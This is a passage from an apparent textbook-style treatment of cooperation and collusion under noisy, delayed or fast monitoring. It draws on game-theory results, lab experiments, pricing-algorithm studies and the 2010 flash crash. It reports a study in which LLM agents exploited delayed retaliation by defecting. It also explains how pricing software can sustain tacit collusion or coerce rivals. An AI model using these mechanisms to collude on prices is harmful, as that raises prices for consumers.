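But A gains 2 points from that false entry, since it earns 5 in the punishment round instead of 3. If A can edit the log, it has a motive to add more false entries. Suppose the log is normally right 95% of the time, and B believes that A also changes 30% of B's good entries to bad ones. B then expects punishment after about 34% of its honest rounds and 97% of its defections. That difference is 63 percentage points, but it must be about 67 for a single round of retaliation to deter defection. B's belief alone would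 therefore make it stop cooperating, even if A had never touched the log.

Relying on a third party moves the problem to that party. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers players who can observe and talk only to their neighbors in a network. They can achieve the full range of cooperative payoffs if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the rest connected. Otherwise, a single intermediary between two groups could alter or withhold everything that passes between them. A log with one operator has much the same weakness, unless the agents have another way to check it.

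The agents could occasionally audit each other. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) study players who can, at a cost, observe one another's current actions accurately. They show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without explicit communication, whatever the observation cost. An audit can also catch errors in a log that both agents rely on. Such errors cause no disagreement between the agents, whereas a mistake in one of two separate records sometimes shows up as a mismatch.

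Both agents also have to read the original log entry. If each company's language model summarizes the log before its negotiating agent sees it, the summaries are private signals again, even if the log is accurate. Each agent should also be allowed to act once it has read the entry, because waiting for an endless exchange of read receipts would recreate the electronic mail game.

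## Why reacting faster can destroy cooperation

Automated agents usually react faster than the people they replace. If they can observe each other perfectly, this speed should help them cooperate, because a defector has less time to profit. In the early 1990s, for example, a computer system called ATPCO began letting airlines change fares quickly and track their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea cite the US Department of Justice's view that this made it easier for airlines to keep fares high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

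### Speed when every move is visible

Friedman and Oprea tested the effect of speed by having pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and each saw the other's current choice almost at once. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, worth 50 cents. In other sessions, the researchers divided the minute into eight turns or let only one choice count.

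The table shows the median share of the minute that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after some practice. The payoffs in the first two columns are for a full minute.

| Defecting alone | Mutual defection | Near-continuous moves | Eight turns | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four versions | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

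Players typically responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds. Even when the payoff for defecting alone was 18, a player who defected alone for that long gained only 0.08 points, or less than half a cent. In a game with eight turns, the same player would gain a full point before the other could respond.

Fast reactions also made cooperation easier to restore, because a player who offered to cooperate lost almost nothing if the other refused. When a player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed it 85% of the time.

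In further sessions with between 2 and 60 turns, cooperation fell almost linearly as the turns got longer. With two or four turns it never got started, and with 60 it came close to the near-continuous level. But these players always knew whether a defection had happened.

### More patience or more speed

Pearce and colleagues showed that reacting faster can make cooperation harder when players see each other's behavior through noise. A lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but when the rate is already low, shorter periods or reporting lags make it harder.

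Suppose sellers A and B earn the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per day and see only the market price. Random demand moves the day's average price with a standard deviation of 1.3, and a seller who cheats lowers it by 1 on average. The interest rate is 10% a day, which is high because it includes the chance that the market closes. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) used the same numbers in an experiment, except that every payoff was one point lower.

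The sellers start a permanent price war if the price falls below a trigger level. The chance of a war is p after a period in which both cooperate and q after a period in which one cheats. By the same arithmetic as for Green and Porter's price wars, the threat deters cheating only if q − 2p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. If the sellers choose their output once a day, the best trigger gives p = 9.9% and q = 30.3%, so q − 2p is 0.104, just below the 0.105 needed to sustain cooperation.

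A discount factor of 0.99 would lower the requirement to 0.010, and the sellers could reach it in two ways. One is for the interest rate to fall to 1% a day. Each day's price would still contain as much evidence as before, so the sellers could use a much lower trigger, which would rarely cause a war by accident, and average 2.76 a day.

If they instead chose their output ten times a day at the original interest rate, δ would also be 0.99. But each decision would depend on only a tenth of a day's prices. q − 2p would be at most 0.0002, far below 0.010, so the sellers couldn't cooperate at all.

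Faster reporting has a similar drawback. With daily price reports, each seller can react to part of the week's evidence before the rest arrives, whereas a single weekly report lets sellers judge the whole week at once.

### Rare bad news and rare good news

The harm from a shorter period depends on how news arrives. Pearce and colleagues modeled evidence that comes in sudden, separate events, with punishments that hurt both players. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that frequent moves in this model still allow limited cooperation if the events are bad news, which defection makes more common, but rule out cooperation if they are good news, which cooperation makes more common.

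A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the signal that triggers punishment is L times as likely when one player cheats, and that honest players lose H per period on average to punishments they don't deserve. A cheat then loses LH. To cancel a gain of 2 from cheating, the extra loss of (L − 1)H must be at least 2, so H must be at least 2/(L − 1). The average payoff can therefore be no higher than

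3 − 2/(L − 1).

This is better than the mutual-defection payoff of 1 only if L is above 2.

Suppose two business partners receive an average of one complaint a week when both work, and four when one shirks. Over a very short period they will almost never get more than one complaint, so a single complaint is the only evidence they can use. However short the period, a complaint is four times as likely when one partner shirks, so the likelihood ratio L is 4 and the partners' average payoff can be at most 2.33.

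The partners could do better by moving less often. If each chose once a week whether to work, they could punish only after a week with five complaints. That happens in 37% of weeks when one partner shirks but only 0.4% of weeks when both work. L is then about 100, which allows an average payoff of up to 2.98.

Now suppose the events are new orders, which arrive four times a week when both partners work and once a week when one shirks. The strongest evidence of shirking is a period with no orders.

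| Period length | How many times likelier an empty period is if one shirks (L) | Highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20.1 | 2.90 |
| 3 days | 3.6 | 2.24 |
| 2 days | 2.4 | 1.53 |
| 1 day | 1.5 | 1.00 (no cooperation) |

Most hours are empty even when both partners work, so an empty hour is almost no evidence of shirking, though an empty week is suspicious. Once the period is shorter than about 1.6 days, partners can't sustain cooperation however patient they are, because any rule strict enough to deter shirking would punish honest partners too often.

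The same difference applies to automated monitoring. An alarm that goes off when someone breaks into a system is bad news, and it remains informative however often an agent checks it. A routine confirmation that all is well is good news, but an agent learns very little from not receiving one in the last second.

### Noise that arrives continuously

Many signals, such as a market price that drifts up and down all day, don't arrive as sudden good or bad news. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's own 2007 result concerns two firms that sell the same product in a market with this kind of price.

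They proved that collusion becomes impossible when three conditions all hold. Noisy information must arrive continuously, without sudden events. The firms must be able to change their output quickly in response. The signals must depend only on total output, so that they don't reveal which firm produced too much. Under these conditions, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls toward the ordinary competitive level as the period length shrinks to zero.

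The sellers in the earlier example meet the first and third conditions. The table shows what happens as they move more or less often, with the interest rate held at 10% a day.

| Time between moves | Highest possible q − 2p | Needed for cooperation | Can they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.323 | 0.350 | No |
| 2 days | 0.225 | 0.221 | Yes |
| 1 day | 0.104 | 0.105 | No |
| 1/2 day | 0.036 | 0.051 | No |
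| 1/4 day | 0.008 | 0.025 | No |
| 1/10 day | 0.0002 | 0.010 | No |

With three days between moves, a seller who cheats profits for too long before the other can respond, and with one day or less, the sellers have too little evidence. Shortening the period lowers the requirement, but it lowers the quality of the evidence much faster.

Averaging over a longer period reduces noise more. Over four days, the standard deviation of the average price is 0.65, half the daily figure. Over six hours, it is 2.6, twice the daily figure. Cheating lowers the average price by 1 in either case, which is easy to notice over four days but hard to notice over six hours.

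Even over six hours, a very low price would still be strong evidence of cheating. If the sellers punished only after prices that low, there would be few false alarms, but cheating would rarely trigger punishment, so the threat would be too weak. To deter cheating, they have to set the trigger closer to normal prices, where cheating and bad luck are hard to tell apart.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that when the period is already short, shortening it further makes false alarms more frequent. Cutting the period to a quarter cuts the gain from one period of cheating to about a quarter, but the chance of a false alarm per period falls only to about half. With four times as many periods, false alarms per day roughly double. As the period keeps shrinking, price wars eventually destroy everything the firms could gain by colluding.

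In a second version of the model, prices change gradually, and the price level at any moment makes it obvious whether the firms are restricting output. Collusion still fails when the firms move often enough, because the price level reflects everything they have produced over a long time, and cheating for a few minutes barely affects it.

### Why the sellers can't simply wait

Fast sellers could try to behave like slow ones by agreeing to hold their output for two days, ignore the first day's price and start a war only if the two-day average fell below 4.9. The table suggests that this plan would work if they could move only every two days, but it fails if they can also move after the first day.

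Suppose the price averages 7.5 on the first day because demand happens to be strong. The second day's price would then have to fall below 2.3 to trigger a war. If A cheats on the second day, the chance of a war is only 2%, compared with 0.2% if it doesn't. The extra risk reduces A's payoff by less than 0.3 points on average, while cheating adds 2.

If the first day's price is low instead, A can cut its output on the second day to avoid a price war. A knows it can make up for a bad first day, so it is more willing to overproduce on that day too.

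A also expects B to cut output after a low price, since B wants to avoid the price war too. A would therefore keep all the profit from overproducing on the first day and bear only part of the cost of raising the price again on the second. B reasons the same way, so both overproduce from the start. Sannikov and Skrzypacz see this as the main reason collusion fails. Flexibility helps a firm that acts alone, but here it encourages each firm to cheat because it expects the other to share the cost.

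### When nobody knows who cheated

As in Green and Porter's model, the price depends only on total output, so firms can't tell from it whom to punish. If firms took turns, only one at a time would be tempted to cheat, which might seem to solve the problem.

Suppose the firms take turns, with one producing the monopoly output while the other produces nothing. The idle firm is tempted to sell secretly. To deter secret sales, the firms agree that a low price extends the active firm's turn. But the active firm can then overproduce to push the price down and extend its own turn. Any reward that discourages one firm from cheating encourages the other to cheat. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that this problem remains even if the firms can make binding agreements to pay each other money.

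There are exceptions. If the active firm is already producing at full capacity, it can't push the price down, and payments between the firms can sustain full collusion. Selling different products can also help, because separate prices may show which firm cheated. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect little benefit if the products are so similar that either firm's cheating affects both prices in nearly the same way.

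The companies that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem. They first agreed on a target price. When prices came in low, the European executives blamed the American company ADM at a dinner in Chicago, and an ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing, but the others couldn't prove it from the price.

The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output every month. Any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The companies could now see who had cheated, and each monthly figure combined many days of evidence, so they no longer had to rely on a continuous signal of total output. One case can't confirm the theory, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that many cartels have collected data on individual members' sales.

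### The best speed is in between

Collusion therefore works best when periods are of moderate length. In an example from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, two firms face a 10% annual interest rate, and sharing the monopoly profit would give each firm 12.5% more than it earns under ordinary competition. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, they can gain at most 1.5%. Moving more often than once a year already reduces what these firms can gain.

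If each firm could see how fast the other could move, both would choose an intermediate speed. If they chose in secret, both would choose the fastest speed possible, because a faster firm can react to prices as they change, and collusion would collapse. Two companies buying pricing software might face the same problem, since neither can easily check how often the other's program can act.

How often agents can move matters only if information arrives at least as often. A program that can change its output every second but gets market data once a week has nothing new to react to between updates. Sannikov and Skrzypacz conclude that the slower of the two frequencies determines how much collusion is possible.

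### What speed does to the evidence

Sugaya and Wolitzky give a more general account of why reacting faster does not help. Their limit on cooperation depends on detectability relative to 1 − δ. When periods are short, 1 − δ is roughly the interest rate times the period length, so halving the period halves 1 − δ.

With continuous noise, halving the period halves both detectability and 1 − δ, so their ratio stays the same. This also holds when news comes in sudden events, because half the time brings half as many events on average. In the sellers' market, detectability is 0.061 over a tenth of a day and 0.0059 over a hundredth, while 1 − δ is 0.010 and 0.0010. The ratio is about 6 in both cases. It depends on the interest rate and the noise, but no longer on how fast the sellers move.

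By this measure, extra speed would neither help nor harm cooperation once periods are short. The collapse that Sannikov and Skrzypacz found also requires that the signals don't show who cheated. When signals do identify the cheater, Sugaya and Wolitzky's results allow cooperation with arbitrarily short periods if the interest rate is low enough.

With a separate signal about each seller, punishments and rewards can be small transfers of future profit between A and B, which mostly cancel out over time if both are honest. But honest sellers don't recover the profit they lose in a price war, even if later news is good.

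Online shops that see each other's posted prices exactly are much like the players in the 60-second game, so faster pricing programs should make collusion easier for them. Suppliers that offer secret discounts and see only a noisy market price are closer to Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms, so faster programs should make collusion harder for them.

### A test with people

In 2012, Bigoni and colleagues reported an experiment at Tilburg University to test whether people show this pattern. The 96 participants played in pairs, and each player produced either 3 or 4 units. The price was 12 minus total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. Players saw the price but not each other's output.

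The researchers varied whether players could change their output every round, every two rounds or every three. At the end of each one-, two- or three-round period, the market continued with probability 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74, to match an interest rate of 10% per round. In theory, collusion was possible only when players could change their output every two rounds. Each participant played in seven markets, with a new partner each time.

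Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) expanded their experiment in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, running more sessions and letting some participants chat before each market. The table shows how often players without chat chose the cooperative output.

| Rounds between decisions | 2012 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 22.9% |

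The overall differences were not statistically significant in either version. The 2012 paper found more support for the theory in how behavior changed with experience. In the first few markets, cooperation was most common when players could move every round, but it then declined. The share of players who opened by cooperating fell by about 5 percentage points per market with one round between decisions and by 4.5 points with three. It did not fall with two.

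The two-round treatment was also the only one in which opening with cooperation earned more than opening with defection. This suggests that people quickly see the benefit of fast punishment but need experience to notice the harm of acting on poor evidence.

The evidence is weak, though. Participants met only others from their own group of eight, so each treatment in the 2012 experiment had only four independent groups. In the last four markets, players cooperated significantly more with two rounds between decisions than with three. The difference between one round and two, which matters most for the claim that speed does harm, was not significant.

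In the 2019 experiment, Bigoni and colleagues found that players who could chat beforehand colluded significantly more often with two rounds between decisions than with one or three. The pattern was less clear without chat, possibly because those players had too much trouble agreeing to collude for speed to make a difference. Being able to chat had a much larger effect than the time between decisions.

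The theory also predicted only small differences at these speeds. With the continuation probabilities in the experiment, the best trigger falls 6% short of what cooperation requires when players move every round, exceeds it by 3% when they move every two rounds, and falls 8% short when they move every three. People would be unlikely to notice such narrow margins over seven markets. If players moved every quarter of a round, the best trigger would fall about 70% short, so an experiment with much faster moves would be a stronger test.

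## Lags, unequal speed and deliberate delay

The sellers in the previous section could act before they had enough evidence. Many agents also have to act before the evidence arrives, because messages take time to travel and a large model takes time to answer. Some of this delay is unavoidable, and it is shorter for some rivals than for others. Agents can also delay on purpose to let evidence build up.

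### A dilemma with delayed moves

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had two language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each could switch between cooperating and defecting once a second. A switch took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay, and any reply took just as long. With a 5-second delay, an agent that defected alone therefore earned 5 instead of 3 for at least five seconds. The agents saw each other's moves without error, so lag was the only obstacle.

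The researchers used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, and ran ten trials with each model at each delay, from 0 to 20 seconds. Every second, an agent received the current state of play and a log of switches from the last 15 seconds. It then described the other player's character, predicted what would follow from cooperating or defecting, and chose a move. The researchers told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximize their own reward, but never suggested exploiting the delay.

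Over the last 20 seconds of each trial, mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell substantially with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other moved in the opposite direction, while mutual defection hardly changed. By contrast, people in Friedman and Oprea's 60-second games cooperated less as replies got slower.

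The agents' written reasons help explain the fall. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this as a sign of patience, and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues interpret this as exploiting the delay. It could equally be a mistake, since the agent knew about the lag but still treated a reply that hadn't arrived yet as forgiveness.

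Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower retaliation. At moderate delays, both agents are tempted to defect and each has time to retaliate, so one defection sets off a chain. At long delays the temptation is greater, but the chain moves too slowly to do as much damage. To check this, they built a simple agent that plays tit-for-tat 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. Over 500 trials per setting, it produced much the same curve. In one version that probability rises by 0.1 per second of delay and reaches 1 at 10 seconds, so any recovery at longer delays must come from slower retaliation.

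But slow retaliation may look harmless only because the game was short. In 60 seconds, a first defection leaves time for about ten more moves in the chain of retaliation at a 5-second delay, but only one at 20 seconds. In a longer game, the remaining moves would still come. The 15-second log also complicates the comparison, because at a 20-second delay an agent's own brief defection has dropped out of its log by the time the punishment arrives.

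The sample was also small. If each trial either ended in steady cooperation or didn't, ten trials would give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The researchers also gave both agents the same personality, with the highest scores for agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest for conscientiousness. Such agents often defected once and soon went back to cooperating, which shortens feuds. The drop at moderate delays fits both the theory and the human evidence. The recovery at long delays would have to appear in a longer game and with other personalities before a designer could rely on it.

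### When one side is faster

Both agents in that experiment had the same delay, but speeds differ widely in real markets. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers over about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within the hour. One changed them once a day, early in the morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

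The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones' price changes. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times over the next three days than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. The other fast retailer made 0.3 more changes, an increase of 34%. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

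Brown and MacKay's explanation involves no collusion. A slow retailer knows that a fast rival will undercut its price before it can respond. Cutting its price would therefore win few customers, so it keeps the price high. The fast retailer can then charge more too while staying slightly cheaper. In a simulation fitted to these retailers, average prices were 5% higher than if all five had set prices at the same moment, and profits were 10% higher. The 5% figure depends on the model, and slower retailers may also charge more for other reasons. In the model, each firm also prefers a speed different from its rival's, so unequal speeds can persist even if every firm can buy the same software.

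A fast firm can do more if it also commits to a pricing rule. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, compare the effects of speed and commitment in an example with two otherwise identical firms. Commitment means the firm rarely reprograms its rule, though the rule may change prices many times a day. The slower rival cares only about its current profit.

| What firm A has | A's price | Rival's price | A's profit |
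|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

If the two firms colluded perfectly, each would charge 2.00 and earn 1.00. With both advantages, A earns more than 1.00 without any agreement. Its program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the program immediately switches to A's most profitable price. The rival's most profitable alternative is to charge 1.14, which earns it 0.76, no more than it earns by charging 2.15.

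This is deterrence, but unlike ordinary collusion, it doesn't require the rival to care about the future, because punishment comes so fast. The newer version of Brown and MacKay's paper reports simulations in which rivals that learn their prices by trial and error also quickly end up near this outcome.

The example assumes that A reads the rival's price perfectly. Under the rule, if A's software recorded 2.14 instead of 2.15, A would drop its price to 1.38. A practical rule would need to allow for small differences, and the rival could then lower its price slightly without triggering the drop.

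Losing speed can also raise profits. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied gasoline retailers after an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices. Competition softened and margins rose. Byrne and colleagues attribute this to commitment, since a firm that can't see its rivals' latest prices can't quickly match them. Regulators who slow only one firm may therefore make customers worse off.

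### Waiting until everyone has seen the evidence

When lags vary, one agent may see evidence of a defection today while the other won't see it until next week. If the first agent starts punishing immediately, the other may not know why. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) solve this in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* by having both sides wait before responding.

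Suppose two suppliers deal with each other every day, and evidence about each day's behavior arrives within six days. They can treat their relationship as seven separate games, one for each day of the week. Their actions on a Monday depend only on what happened on earlier Mondays. By the next Monday, both have all the evidence about the previous Monday, so there is no lag within each game.

The drawback is that each game's rounds are a week apart, so a daily discount factor of δ becomes δ⁷ within each game. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger therefore needs a δ of at least 0.91 instead of 0.5. If evidence could take 29 days, the suppliers would need 30 games and a δ of about 0.98. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this works for any signal, accurate or noisy. As long as the lag is bounded, sufficiently patient players can achieve any outcome they could achieve without a lag.

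The method requires a date on each piece of evidence so the suppliers know which game it belongs to. For automated agents, that means logging both when an action happened and when the report of it arrived.

Deliberate delay also requires a limit on the lag. If some reports can arrive arbitrarily late or never, no waiting time is long enough to guarantee that both sides have seen everything. Fudenberg and colleagues show that patient players can still cooperate in two such settings. In one, there are two players and any evidence that arrives is almost perfectly accurate. In the other, the evidence is noisy, but the players can tell each other every period what they have seen, and they stop cooperating if their reports disagree.

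Waiting this way deals with late evidence but doesn't make it more accurate. Each Monday's decision still depends on individual reports from earlier Mondays, any of which may be noisy. To reduce false alarms, players have to judge many signals together.

### Pooling the evidence and hiding the score

The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model see each price as it comes in, so they know when cheating is fairly safe. Rahman's *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (2014) shows that very patient players can come close to full cooperation, even with extremely frequent moves and continuous noise, if someone keeps them from knowing when cheating is fairly safe.

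A mediator, which could be a program, privately tells each player what to do in every period. It nearly always recommends cooperation but occasionally, at random, recommends defection. It also keeps a secret score for each player over a block of time, such as a week. At the end of the block, it publishes all the recommendations and scores. Any player whose score has passed a threshold receives a lower payoff in the future, and all scores reset to zero.

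The score must count against players who cheat without letting honest players work out their own scores. Suppose a public signal rises more often when both players do the same thing than when only one cooperates. If the mediator tells A to cooperate, it counts a rise against A when it has told B to defect, and slightly in A's favor when it has told B to cooperate. A sees the signal rise but doesn't know B's instructions, so A can't tell which way its score is likely to have moved.

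If A obeys, the good and bad effects on its score cancel on average, and the score wanders at random. If A defects, the signal rises less often when B cooperates and more often when B defects. Both changes push A's score toward the threshold. A never learns that it is safe, so there is never a good time for it to defect.

Longer blocks reduce false alarms because the threshold rises in proportion to block length, while random movements in the score grow only with the square root of that length. The table applies Rahman's formulas to a case where the threshold rises by 1 per day and the score's daily random movement has a standard deviation of 1. In this version of the game, the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The third column assumes very patient players and leaves out the small loss from the recommended defections.

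| Length of block | Chance of punishing an honest player | Gains from cooperation lost to punishment | Highest workable interest rate per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16% | All | None |
| 4 days | 2.3% | 42% | 3% |
| 9 days | 0.13% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 16 days | 0.003% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 25 days | 0.00003% | 8% | 0.0003% |

The last column shows that longer blocks require much more patience. As punishment becomes rarer, it has to become harsher to deter equally well, and eventually even the loss of all future cooperation isn't enough. Nine-day blocks can work at an annual interest rate of up to about 20%, but 16-day blocks need a rate of around half a percent or less. These rates include the chance that the relationship ends. "Near-full cooperation" therefore requires players with almost unlimited patience. Rahman chose this threshold to simplify the proof and leaves open which threshold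 would work best.

This kind of pooling also requires that a defection's effect on the signal depend on what the other player does. If the effect is always the same, Rahman uses another method, in which the mediator reveals its instructions after every period and uses the defections it recommends to one player to check secretly on the other. Together, the two methods cover every version of this two-player game in which the signal contains any information about defection.

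Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, applies both ideas to the market in which Sannikov and Skrzypacz had found collusion impossible. The pooling method is less general there. Rahman's *Online Appendix* notes that it fails for some demand curves, including straight lines, and can't deter extremely small deviations unless firms must change output in steps or pay a cost to adjust it.

Rahman suggests that trade associations can do part of the mediator's work. In one cartel case he cites, a company reported its citric acid sales to an association every month, and Swiss accountants audited the figures once a year. A shared pricing service could run the full scheme more easily, since it already sends each client recommendations that the others don't see.

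### A laboratory test of delayed signals

In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) tested the theoretical prediction that delaying and pooling signals should help. They found the opposite in an experiment with 248 students at the University of Minnesota.

Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with periods of 0.15 seconds. In each period, each player earned 15 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 and the other player earned nothing. After each period, the match continued with probability 699/700, so it lasted 105 seconds on average. Players saw only a line on the screen, not each other's choices. The line rose with probability 3/4 if both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise.

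Some pairs saw the line move in real time, while others saw nothing until the end of each 15-second block, when 100 signals arrived together. The batch is far more informative than any single signal, because about 25 of the 100 signals are bad if both players cooperate throughout and about 50 are bad if one defects throughout.

If players' strategies depend only on what both can see, they can average at most 10 points per period in equilibrium with real-time signals, but more than 14.5 when signals arrive in batches. The simplest pooling rule, which punishes only if every signal in a batch is bad, would give 14 points with batches of five signals. With 20 signals, that rule would deter cheating only if matches lasted more than 1,000 years on average, so larger batches need a rule that punishes whenever too many signals are bad.

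In other treatments, players could announce before each block how often they would cooperate and how they would respond to the signals. A final treatment slowed the game to one second per period and adjusted the payments so that players earned money at the same rate. The table shows the results implied by the researchers' estimates, which assume that delay has the same effect with and without announcements.

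| Treatment | Cooperation | Points per period |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time signals | 56% | 9.9 |
| Signals in batches | 46% | 8.6 |
| Real-time signals, with announcements | 67% | 11.3 |
| Signals in batches, with announcements | 57% | 10.0 |
| Real-time signals, one-second periods | 53% | 9.6 |

Delay reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, and announcements raised it by about 11. Slowing the game had no significant effect. Delay also hurt players in a pilot with 66 people and different parameters.

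Delay hurt cooperation mostly at the start. Pairs with delayed signals were less likely to open with mutual cooperation, and once the researchers accounted for the first move, delay had no significant remaining effect. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that delay makes it harder for players to learn what sort of partner they have. That fits the benefit of announcements, which told players about each other's plans directly.

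The equilibrium calculation assumes that both players already know the plan, but the students had to discover one. Waiting 15 seconds for any news made that harder. Two companies could remove much of this problem by giving their agents a pooling rule in advance, but agents that meet as strangers would still face it. The test also provides little evidence about Rahman's full scheme, because nobody gave the players secret recommendations or kept scores.

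### When a delay needs enforcement

One objection to deliberate delay is that it rewards the defector. With the usual payoffs, each extra period before the response adds 2 points to the gain from cheating. A supplier in the seven-game arrangement could cheat every day for a week and gain 14 extra points before the first punishment.

In that arrangement, however, the suppliers punish each day of cheating separately, on the same weekday in later weeks. If δ is above 0.91, the losses from punishment outweigh the gain from cheating. The suppliers also need no contract to make them wait, because waiting is the best response to a partner who waits. Suppose A learns on Tuesday that B cheated on Monday. B's behavior on Tuesdays depends only on earlier Tuesdays, so A would gain nothing in the long run by punishing B that day and would damage the Tuesday game, in which both are still cooperating.

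Pooled evidence is different because the players may want to act on part of it, as the sellers did when they tried to judge a two-day average. Even if they sincerely promise to wait, they can still use what they already know. Rahman makes the same criticism of Pearce and colleagues' scheme. If the signals are public and nobody delays them, one piece of good news removes the fear of punishment for the rest of the block.

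Something therefore has to keep the players from using partial evidence. A pricing platform could lock each seller's price for two days, so that a seller can't act on what it learns on the first day. A data provider could release sales figures only once a week. If neither is possible, a mediator like Rahman's can let everyone see the signals while hiding how it counts them. Each solution depends on a party that the players can't easily bypass. For example, a seller with its own daily data could get around the weekly release.

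Even an enforced delay helps only if it improves the evidence more than it increases the temptation to defect. In the sellers' market, two days between moves allowed cooperation but three days did not. If the evidence is already accurate, as in Nishimoto and colleagues' game, waiting can't improve it and only gives a defector more time.

### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

The best-known case of a delay stopping a spiral among fast programs comes from the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. Chilton (2010) recounts in *Crash Cart* that buyers were becoming scarce when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. Chilton, then a commissioner at the US futures regulator, stressed that there was no single culprit.

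The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It therefore sold faster when other programs traded more with one another, even if no new buyers appeared. In an earlier sale of the same size, the same trader had worked partly by hand, taking price and time into account, and needed more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts. This time the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes.

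At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying interest grew and prices began to recover. The selling program kept running until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on stopping it.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It had an interest in saying so, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. Prices had fallen far enough that buyers might have returned anyway. Still, the timing and the continued selling make it plausible that five seconds, a long time for programs that trade many times a second, were enough to stop the downward spiral.

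The pause covered only one market. According to Chilton, the trouble had spread within minutes as traders moved to other venues. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that US regulators later approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

None of this is evidence about strategic signaling. The selling program wasn't making threats or testing anyone's resolve, and because it sold regardless of price, other traders couldn't have changed its behavior by rewarding or punishing it. The spiral came from a shortage of buyers, and a pause gives buyers time to return. A feud between two tit-for-tat players comes from each retaliating against the other, so it would resume where it left off unless the pause also brought new information or a reason to forgive.

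The exchange could also stop everyone at once, so nobody gained by acting during the pause. Rival companies and armies usually have nobody who can do this. If only one side pauses, for example so that a person can review a warning, the other can keep moving.

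## Costly signals under noise and time pressure

A side that pauses alone may want to assure its rival that it isn't weak. But a weak side would say the same, since it loses nothing by saying so. A costly signal is an act that conveys intent or resolve because a sender that lacked that intent or resolve would lose more than it gained by the act.

### When a cost separates the sincere from the bluffers

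Suppose country A tells country B to leave a disputed territory or face war. A may be resolved, meaning it would fight, or bluffing. A peaceful withdrawal is worth 10 to a resolved A and 4 to a bluffing A, which cares less about the territory. B initially thinks there is a 25% chance that A is resolved, and it will withdraw only if its estimate rises to at least 50%.

A can send troops to the border at a cost it will never get back. If B withdraws whenever it sees the troops, any cost between 4 and 10 separates the two types. A resolved A pays it and a bluffing A doesn't, so the troops reveal which one B is facing. Below 4, both types send troops and B learns nothing. Above 10, neither does. In general, the act must cost less than the response is worth to a sincere sender and more than it is worth to a bluffer. (A cost can also separate senders who value the response equally, if the act is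 cheaper for the sincere one.)

Now suppose that B relies on software that reads satellite images and is sometimes wrong, equally often in both directions.

| Error rate | Costs that separate the types | Chance that A is resolved, given a report of troops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 to 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 3.2 to 8 | 75% |
| 20% | 2.4 to 6 | 57% |
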